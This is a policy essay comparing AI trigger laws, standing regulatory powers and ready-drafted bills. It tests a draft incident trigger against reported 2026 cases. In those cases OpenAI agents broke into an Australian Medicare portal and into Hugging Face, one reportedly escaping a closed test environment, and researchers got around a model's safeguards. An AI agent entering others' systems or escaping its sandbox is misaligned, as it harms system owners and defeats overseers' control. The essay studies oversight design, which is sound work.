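O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose an *automatability trigger*, which would bring a rule into force once AI can do most of the work of complying with it, regardless of how dangerous AI is. The two generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, and the proposal is an attempt at a compromise. It would limit the cost of regulation for people who fear premature rules, while still giving people who fear AI an enacted law.

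The reasoning is that AI should make compliance cheaper. AI systems can already help to test other models, write transparency reports and watch for security incidents, and they should become better and cheaper at these tasks. A rule that would bankrupt a small developer today might cost it very little in a few years. But nobody knows when that will happen, so a legislature that acts now in the expectation of cheap compliance risks imposing high costs on developers. A trigger avoids this risk by keeping the rule dormant until the tools to comply cheaply exist.

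Their example is a bill that fines anyone who exports certain model weights without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computation and that substantially help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen, either by raising the chance of success by 50 percent or by halving the cost. At present, testing for this takes human experts and a lot of money. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed which

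- could tell whether the bill covered a given model,
- wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of harmless models and missed at most 1 percent of dangerous ones,
- was available to every affected company on fair terms for no more than $10,000 per model, and
- produced a summary that a person could easily check.

All the numbers are illustrative. The price limit is the cleverest part, because hardly any developer could call the test a burden if it costs at most a thousandth as much as training.

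The error rates would be much harder to establish. To show that a test misses at most 1 percent of dangerous models, the Secretary needs dangerous models to try it on. Even a perfect score on 300 such models would be only fairly strong evidence, because a test that misses 1 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of catching them all. There are not 300 different models that experts have confirmed can help a novice make a pathogen, and confirming each one would require the slow human trials that the automated test is supposed to replace. The Secretary has "reasonable discretion" and could accept weaker evidence, but a company could then challenge the decision. A reluctant Secretary could instead wait for years.

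O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the main danger: AI may be able to help make pathogens before it can cheaply test for that ability. The trigger, as designed, would then not fire in time. They also note that a malicious developer could use the automated test during training to make a model better at engineering pathogens.

They expect the law itself to create a market for the test, but the first seller would have to build the test before anyone was required to buy it, because the law takes effect only once the test exists. Companies that don't want the law have no reason to help. The two writers suggest subsidies and advance purchase commitments, which would probably be necessary.

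Automatability triggers also cannot help with a pause. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights. AI can speed up paperwork, but it cannot shorten a required waiting period or a 90-day suspension. This kind of trigger therefore suits rules about testing and reporting, which legislatures have already been willing to pass without one.

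### A treaty with a condition

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in November 2024. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came "too close to loss of control". The AI safety institutes that several governments had founded would certify when that point had been reached. Specialised systems, such as those for finding medicines, could continue, as could more general ones if the developer convinced a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year.

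That figure comes from nuclear reactor safety and is equivalent to one failure in 50,000 years. Engineers can estimate such risks for a reactor because they know how often pumps and valves fail and how one failure leads to another. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system might escape control. Regulators couldn't confirm the figure from experience either, because they would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure to be reasonably sure of it. If a regulator took the figure literally, no highly capable general model would pass.

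Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) developed the idea into something closer to a draft treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Models above a compute threshold need oversight. The institutes test these models at intervals during development, and private auditors check the developer's security and management. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the country concerned must ensure that its development is paused. Unlike several other proposals, this treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory, and ideally it would also cover military models.

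The draft is ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. It states that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but the pause begins only if they determine that it does. For most advanced models, the institutes would probably be neither convinced that the model was safe nor able to show that it was dangerous. One more sentence in the draft could settle whether the pause applies to these models.

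The proposal also does not explain what happens if the institutes disagree. If any one institute could start a pause, a country could use its institute to stop its rivals' companies, but requiring all of them to agree would let any country block a pause to protect its own. The proposal leaves the compute threshold to the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed other proposals for international agreements and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a ten-thousandfold range.

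The draft treaty has no article on overrides, but every pause depends on a national government enforcing it against its own developers. The treaty would make cheating easier to notice, since governments could track chip sales, require cloud companies to report big customers, look for data centres from satellites and inspect suspicious sites, but these measures would not force a government to enforce a pause it had openly rejected.

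### Anthropic's framework: a trigger or a power?

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an Advanced AI Framework alongside its proposals on employment. The framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it.

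In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company argues that transparency is no longer sufficient and that government should be able to block dangerous deployments, a power it says goes beyond current law and existing proposals in Congress. The framework lists this as one possible approach. An agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The company has not completed and published a required report or evaluation.
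2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The company's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from deploying more models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

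This is a standing power that the agency can use only when a trigger condition is met. The agency "may" act, so a violation permits a response but does not automatically start one. Anthropic's optional limits would also forbid the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, or require it to ask a court for each remedy. Two separate bodies would then have to be willing to act. If an evaluator reported half of the dangerous models and the agency acted on half of those reports, three in four dangerous models would stay on the market.

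Changing "may" to "must" would turn the framework into a trigger law, but it would also give an evaluator's finding the force of law, and US courts are wary of letting a private body make the final decision. A safer version would require the agency to review the finding, and the ban would start unless the agency rejected the finding within 14 days and published its reasons.

The evaluator therefore matters more than the agency, and the developer picks the evaluator. Anthropic worries that companies will look for a lenient one. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. Random assignment seems worth requiring in every case, since nobody knows beforehand which cases will be important.

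Surprisingly, the four violations do not include serious incidents. A company must report one within 15 days, but even a fatal loss of control would not by itself allow the agency to block anything. If an AI agent disabled a hospital, the agency would have to wait until a risk assessment or evaluation showed that the danger was significant, or until the company missed a report. A drafter could fix this by making a confirmed incident a fifth ground for action.

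The response also has a gap. Forbidding a company to deploy *further* models leaves its present ones on sale, which gives companies a reason to release models early. For urgent cases, Anthropic's proposal would let the agency impose a temporary remedy at once, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. If the danger were imminent, this would be close to the initial 72-hour suspension in the invented law, with a judge deciding what comes after.

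### Is it too early to write conditions into law?

In 2024, the newsletter Transformer argued that it was too early to put specific if-then conditions into law, because the science of testing models was too weak to support them. This was hard to dispute at the time. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a test could noticeably change a model's score. They also quote the British institute's statement that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

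Much of the objection still holds. Anthropic's framework says that AI evaluation is a young discipline and that a mature community of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Estimates of how much AI had sped up the company's research in 2026 were also too imprecise to support a fixed legal threshold.

But METR's finding that capabilities are getting harder to measure suggests that the tests may not become good enough later, as "premature" implies they will. If a legislature waits for reliable tests, models may improve faster than the tests do.

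The objection also applies only to conditions about what a model can do. Regulators don't need a capability test to establish that a hospital lost its systems for 24 hours, or that a company failed to publish a report or refused an evaluator access. In work that Scholefield and colleagues review, the researcher Luca Righetti argues that even easy capability tests are useful, because a model's failure can largely rule out a danger. The law could exempt models that fail such tests, require better safeguards for those that pass, and impose a ban only on stronger evidence, such as a controlled trial in which a model clearly helped novices. Righetti recommends starting with results like that, which would persuade the public as well as experts, and designing tests to look for them.

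Another answer is to make the developer prove that its model is safe. The law then does not have to define danger precisely, but the tests are no better.

### Preparing for the wrong crisis

Legislators will write conditions for the crises they can picture. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible outcomes, and no legislature will draft a response to each. Legislators will draft a handful, probably based on recent news. The World Bank's pandemic bonds did not pay out for an Ebola outbreak that killed thousands because their designers had assumed that a serious epidemic would cross a border.

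A drafter can reduce this risk by describing the harm instead of its cause. The condition "An AI agent disables an essential service for 24 hours" covers cyberattacks, software faults and mistakes that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic's first three violations are even more general, since they do not depend on any theory of what AI might do. But a law that describes the harm takes effect only after the harm has happened. A condition that can be met earlier requires a theory of how the harm would come about, and that theory may be wrong.

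A trigger law can also prescribe the wrong response. Suspending agents does nothing about a model whose weights thieves have already copied, or about a pathogen that someone has already made with a model's help. Anthropic's framework treats the second case separately and recommends early-warning systems, stockpiles and ways of suppressing airborne transmission. These take years to build, so a trigger that began to pay for them during an outbreak would act too late. Measures that take a long time to prepare belong in the part of the law that takes effect immediately.

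### An excuse to do nothing now

A conditional law lets politicians claim to have dealt with AI while nothing changes. Its supporters partly admit this, because the lack of immediate change is part of the appeal. Skladany writes that legislatures could pass adaptive laws now "with few of the laws immediately kicking in", and readers were assured in 2024 that the treaty would not affect any AI that existed then.

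Skladany thinks conditional laws would have the opposite effect. Politicians hesitate because even the people who build AI cannot tell them what it will do. A law with several branches would spare them from guessing, so they would have less reason to put off learning about the subject. He also expects companies to benefit from knowing in advance which rules would follow which events. Both claims are plausible, but he offers no example of a legislature that became more engaged this way.

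A trigger delays action only if action would have come sooner without it. In 2025 the EU already had rules for high-risk AI with a fixed starting date, so the Commission's proposal to make that date depend on technical standards could only postpone them. The US Congress had no comparable rules to postpone, and a trigger there would replace only a law that Congress was unlikely to pass soon. The objection that triggers cause delay is therefore strongest where lawmakers are already willing to act.

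As a simple safeguard, the act could include duties that apply even if its condition is never met, such as requiring companies to keep logs, report incidents and fund independent testing from the first day. Scholefield and colleagues recommend starting with measures of this kind, including reports from cloud companies about large customers. They suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, and incident reports would at least make the harm visible. These duties would also help the trigger work by giving the certifier evidence.

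### Moving the work abroad

If one country halts its developers, those in other countries can continue, and some of the halted work may move there. How much this matters depends on whether the law regulates sales or training. A ban on selling a dangerous model in the EU applies equally to American, Chinese and European companies, so no company gains by moving its laboratory. The developer loses its European sales, and people in Europe lose access to the model. But the ban does not stop anyone from training or using the model in other countries, and some dangers, such as a pathogen, would spread to Europe.

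A halt in training, by contrast, gives developers abroad time to catch up. Scholefield and colleagues cite this competitive pressure as a main reason to prefer an international agreement. Trade restrictions could help enforce it. Under one proposal they review, countries that met the agreed standards would restrict trade in AI products with countries that did not. They also cite research that found treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include a means of enforcement.

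Without waiting for a treaty, a legislature could pass a law halting AI training that takes effect only when another country adopts an equivalent halt. Congress did something similar in 1810, when it made a ban on British or French goods depend on what those countries' governments did. An American act could name China, define an equivalent halt, and start the domestic halt and inspections once the president proclaimed that China had met the definition. Companies could no longer object that they would be stopping alone, and the United States would give up nothing if China refused.

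The certifier would again be the weak point. In 1810 President Madison accepted a promise that France was not keeping, even though French seizures of ships were far easier to see than a training run in a data centre. The act could require evidence from inspections and chip records before any proclamation, and could end the halt automatically if the other country stopped admitting inspectors.

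## Choosing between a trigger, a standing power and a bill kept ready

If so much depends on the person who certifies that the condition has been met, a legislature could drop the trigger and authorise that person to act. It could also write the bill now and vote on it after the crisis. The table compares the three instruments, and the evidence for its last two columns follows.

| | Trigger law | Standing power | Ready bill |
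| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Days, if someone reports the event | Hours | Weeks to more than a year |
| Fit to an unforeseen crisis | Poor, because the response is fixed | Good, if the power is broad | Good, because legislators can still edit the text |
| Risk of abuse | Low, if the condition is narrow | High | Moderate; supporters may add measures they already wanted |
| Risk of inaction | Moderate; nobody reports, or the certifier stalls | High; the official need not act | High; it still needs the votes |
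| Durability | Depends mostly on who pays on the day | Low; the official can withdraw the order | Fairly good, if many legislators voted for it |

### The export-control order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. About a day later, on the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

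No trigger law would have been this fast, and probably no legislature would have thought of this condition. The department used a 2018 export statute that Congress had not written with chatbots in mind. It is still unclear whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could help make a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique revealed only routine defensive work. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested, including a small one from the previous year, could do the same. If Anthropic is right, the order was a false alarm that cut off its customers for 18 days. No independent party published a finding that could settle the matter.

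The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt to a model never receives its weights or code, so it is unclear what the company has exported. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but applied to foreign nationals from every country. A customer sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A standing power can have most of its effect before a court has time to rule on it.

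The Commerce Secretary who imposed the order also decided how it would end. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, he first restored access to Mythos for a list of partners he considered safe. The controls on both models ended on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable on July 1. A senior official said the controls were imposed because Anthropic had reacted recklessly to the government's concerns, Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. An official with a broad power can act on a company's attitude, whereas a trigger law can forbid the certifier to consider it.

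The order also affected companies that received no order. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for approval of a general release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other. The administration finalised a "voluntary framework" for such releases in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered.

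Only days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had asked for a power to block models. In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's June framework, he wrote that safety advocates, including his own company, had mostly supported measures that preserved options, prepared for a fast reaction or improved public information. He wrote that these measures had felt like all that was possible but were "not enough".

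Amodei's complaint applies to trigger laws, though he did not discuss them, because a trigger law is one way to prepare for a fast reaction. He added that a fixed list of requirements can absorb most of a company's effort while missing some of the biggest risks, and that a statute is harder to correct than a company's policy. This is a good argument for giving an official some discretion. But Amodei also wanted an outside assessment and protection against political favouritism, and the June order included neither.

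A legislature can limit a standing power without turning it into a trigger. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a new agency that would check a specific claim of danger within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless outside experts confirmed the danger and the agency issued a written finding within 30 days. A narrow flaw might require only a patch and monitoring, while an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. Three days is too short to test a model from scratch, but Rasser expects the agency to have tested it before release. The agency would build on an existing federal centre that has about 30 staff.

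The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House, sets nearly the opposite default from Rasser's. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model after a serious incident. The company could appeal within 48 hours, but if the secretary did not answer within five days, the appeal would fail and the model would stay off. Under Rasser's rules, the model is released if the agency does nothing. That seems better when nobody has yet been harmed and the evidence is disputed. The bill's default is easier to defend after a confirmed incident, though its shutdown orders have no end date, which invites abuse.

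### Bills written before the crisis

Chatham House observes that crises seldom produce new ways of governing and more often bring existing plans into use. Its main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a global agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States had led work on a draft years before other governments were ready to accept it. This shows that a draft can remain usable for years, but the agreement followed a gradual political shift, so it is weak evidence about what governments do in an emergency.

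For AI, Chatham House recommends that governments agree on the core obligations of an agreement in advance and write the rest as modules, so that they can choose the ones that suit the crisis. Governments would postpone the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who bears the costs, until they formally adopt the agreement. That makes it easier to start drafting, but governments would have to settle those questions during the crisis. Chatham House concedes that whether any such draft is used would still depend on "political will in the moment".

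Three American laws show how fast a prepared text can move. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the blogger gabsherm, describes how each drew on earlier work:

- The bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before. The House of Representatives voted the bill down on September 29 and passed a revised version four days later, after share prices had plunged.
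- The Patriot Act of 2001 contained surveillance proposals that had lacked support before the September 11 attacks. It became law within seven weeks of them.
- The cyber incident reporting law of 2022 drew heavily on the recommendations of a commission that had reported nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, a breach of many US government agencies. Congress passed the law 15 months after the hack became public.

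The two fast laws benefited the groups with the most influence at the time, giving money to banks and powers to security agencies. The slow one required companies to report. A suspension of AI agents would burden companies far more than a reporting duty does, so it would probably take even longer to pass, even with a finished draft. Gabsherm adds that all three texts came from people inside government or close to it, and that more than 3,500 registered lobbyists now work on AI at the federal level. Many of these lobbyists presumably have their own drafts.

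The AI Kill Switch Act is a recent example of a ready bill. Its draft is dated July 13, 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that members of Congress treated the break-in as a reason for more regulation, and that some had already introduced a bill on incident reports in late June. Both bills had been drafted when the policy window opened, but a month later the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to hold hearings.

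### A draft incident trigger

A trigger law could cover the weeks or months that a ready bill takes to pass. The one-page draft below uses remedies from the earlier cases. It is for a national legislature and applies to every developer above a certain size.

1. *Condition.* An AI system enters, alters or disables a computer system that belongs to someone else, anywhere in the world, without the owner's permission. An event that began as a test counts if any of its effects left the test environment.
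2. *Certifier.* The developer or the owner of the affected system reports the event with evidence. Within ten days, the head of the national cybersecurity agency publishes a finding on whether it met the condition. The finding may not consider what the response would cost. If the agency publishes nothing, the event counts as having met the condition.
3. *Response.* For 30 days, the developer may not let that AI system, or any other that shares the fault, run commands on computers outside a closed test environment. The system may go on answering questions.
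4. *Ending.* The response ends on the thirtieth day. The agency may renew it twice, each time for 30 days, if it publishes a finding that the developer has not passed a test of the repair.
5. *Override.* A court may lift the response if the evidence does not support the finding. The legislature may end it early with a bill that contains nothing else, after two votes ten days apart.

The response is much milder than the 90-day shutdown in the invented AI law. It would do less harm in a false alarm, so the firing rule allows a much lower threshold, which doesn't have to require a death or a hospital losing its systems for 24 hours.

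### Testing the draft on the incidents of 2026

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on September 15, and the national cybersecurity officials and the prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email.

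The agent had met the draft law's condition within the first hour, but the law could not have taken effect until someone reported this. The table assumes that the certifier uses all ten days.

| Reporting rule | Report reaches the certifier | Latest date for the finding | Days after the breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, as in 2026 | September 19 | September 29 | 102 |
| Within 72 hours of the developer learning of it | August 15 | August 25 | 67 |
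| The same, with a weekly check of agents' logs | June 29 | July 9 | 20 |

A 30-day response that starts on day 102 would do little good, because the developer would probably have replaced the agent by then. Reporting deadlines usually run from when a company learns of an incident, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days from then. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in, so a duty to look for incidents matters more than a short deadline. The last row also assumes that the weekly check would have found the break-in, which is optimistic given how many runs there were to search.

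OpenAI was again slow to notice when its agent hacked Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that the agent was active for days and that OpenAI found out only after the FBI did. Under the draft, Hugging Face could have started the ten-day period itself, before OpenAI knew about the hack. If the period had instead started with OpenAI's public statement on July 21, the finding would have been due by July 31.

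Whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers this case would depend on its exclusion of incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models were taking a test of their maximum hacking ability, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* says the agent escaped from a closed test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment, so it might still cover an agent that escaped, but it does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies to the Hugging Face break-in, and perhaps to the Medicare one too, since it found that one while reviewing evaluation and training runs.

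The draft trigger would not have taken effect over Fable in June, because nobody reported that the model had entered anyone's system. That would have been the right result on Anthropic's account but not on Sacks's. A danger discovered before any incident needs a standing power rather than a trigger.

The draft may also trigger restrictions too often. OpenAI told Services Australia that its agent had read parts of program files and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Some legislators would think this justified 30 days of restrictions, and others would consider it a false alarm. If agents commit many small break-ins, a large developer could be restricted almost permanently and would lobby hard for repeal. The drafter could reserve the 30-day restrictions for break-ins at public bodies and essential services, and require only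 a repair and a report for other break-ins.

The draft needs at least four reporting rules to work. Developers must check their agents' logs every week, including those of unreleased models. They must report a break-in within 72 hours to both the certifier and the owner of the system. The certifier must have staff on duty to read the reports and pass them to other governments. The response should be shorter, say 15 days, for a developer that finds and reports its own incident, and longer for one that hides it. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in through its own review, and a law that punished every discovery equally would discourage such reviews.

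Australia is now adopting some of these rules by ordinary legislation. On November 10 the government announced mandatory incident reports and a new regulator (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). Developers would also have to assess risks and let third parties evaluate their models (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). A fairly minor incident was enough to produce political will, but the government does not plan to introduce the legislation until 2027.

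### What a trigger adds

How much a trigger improves the chance of a response depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a legislature has enacted a trigger that has a 70 percent chance of surviving until the crisis and, if it survives, a 60 percent chance of firing. If it fires, the response has a 50 percent chance of holding. The chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative, and nobody has the data to estimate them well. The calculation also assumes that two of the five requirements are already met, namely that the law has passed and that the response fits the crisis.

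Suppose also that a legislature without a trigger would have a 30 percent chance of passing an equivalent law after the crisis. A legislature with a trigger can still pass a new law if the trigger fails, so the trigger raises the chance of a response from 30 percent to about 45 percent (0.21 + 0.79 × 0.30). Relying on the trigger alone would be worse than waiting, with only a 21 percent chance.

This assumes that the trigger does not change the chance of a new law. The trigger could lower that chance by making legislators complacent. Before a crisis, they may neglect other preparations because they think the problem is solved, and afterwards they may wait to see whether the trigger works. Let q be the reduced chance of a new law. The trigger does harm if 0.21 + 0.79q is less than 0.30, which happens when q is below about 0.11. For that to happen, complacency would have to remove almost two-thirds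 of the original chance.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as above.

| Input changed | Trigger alone | Trigger and new law | Trigger does harm if q is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Survival 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Survival 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Firing 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Firing 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.52 | Never |
| Holding 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
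| Holding 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.54 | Never |
| New law 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.29 | Never |
| New law 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

"Never" means that the trigger's own chance of working is higher than the original chance of a new law, so the trigger would help even if complacency made a new law impossible.

The last two rows matter most for the choice. Where a legislature would probably act anyway, as Australia's may, complacency need only lower the chance of a new law from 0.60 to below 0.49 for the trigger to do more harm than good. A gridlocked legislature is unlikely to pass a new law even without a trigger, so complacency can do little harm there. The case for a trigger is therefore strongest where new laws are hardest to pass, but the trigger is also hardest to enact there.

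Congress kept passing temporary extensions of unemployment benefits even though an automatic extension already existed, which is some evidence that trigger laws don't make legislators complacent. But that trigger did so little that nobody could rely on it. Legislators are more likely to become complacent when a law looks strong and has never been triggered.

The sum of 0.45 is also correct only if the two chances are independent, and they probably are not. The companies that get the response overridden would also oppose a new law. In the worst case, the trigger holds only in crises where the legislature would have passed a new law anyway. The trigger then adds nothing to the 0.30, but it still brings the response forward by weeks or months. But an override could anger voters and make a new law more likely.

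### Which instrument for which crisis

The instruments work better in sequence than as alternatives. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that activate automatically under defined trigger conditions and remain subject to courts and public scrutiny. An official could demand data or impose temporary restrictions only after the condition was met. This arrangement would have prevented the June order if the condition required an actual incident. It would still let the official adapt the response to an unforeseen crisis.

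A legislature could also keep a bill ready. The draft trigger would restrict the agent for 30 days, the official would deal with anything the draft did not cover, and legislators would use the 30 days to amend and vote on the longer-lasting measures in the bill. The act could schedule that vote, though each chamber of Congress could change its own rules to avoid it.

| If the crisis or measure is like this | Use | Include |
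| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm that outsiders can confirm, such as a break-in or an outage | A trigger with a short, narrow response | Incident reports and log checks from the first day |
| Danger that someone finds before any harm, such as a way around a model's safeguards | A standing power | A written finding within 30 days, or the order lapses |
| A kind of crisis nobody has described | A temporary standing power, then a ready bill in modules | Court review and a fixed end date |
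| Slow harm that statistics record, such as job losses | A trigger with several small steps | A second indicator, and a ready bill for restrictions on AI |
| A long suspension that would cost an organised industry a great deal | A trigger for the first days, then a ready bill | A fallback for hospitals and other users |
| A halt that works only if other countries join | A law that takes effect when they do, with a ready treaty text | Inspections before anyone certifies compliance |
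| Measures that take years to prepare, such as stockpiles | An ordinary law now | Money that does not depend on a trigger |
| Any measure that already has the votes | An ordinary law now | A trigger only for what the majority will not yet accept |
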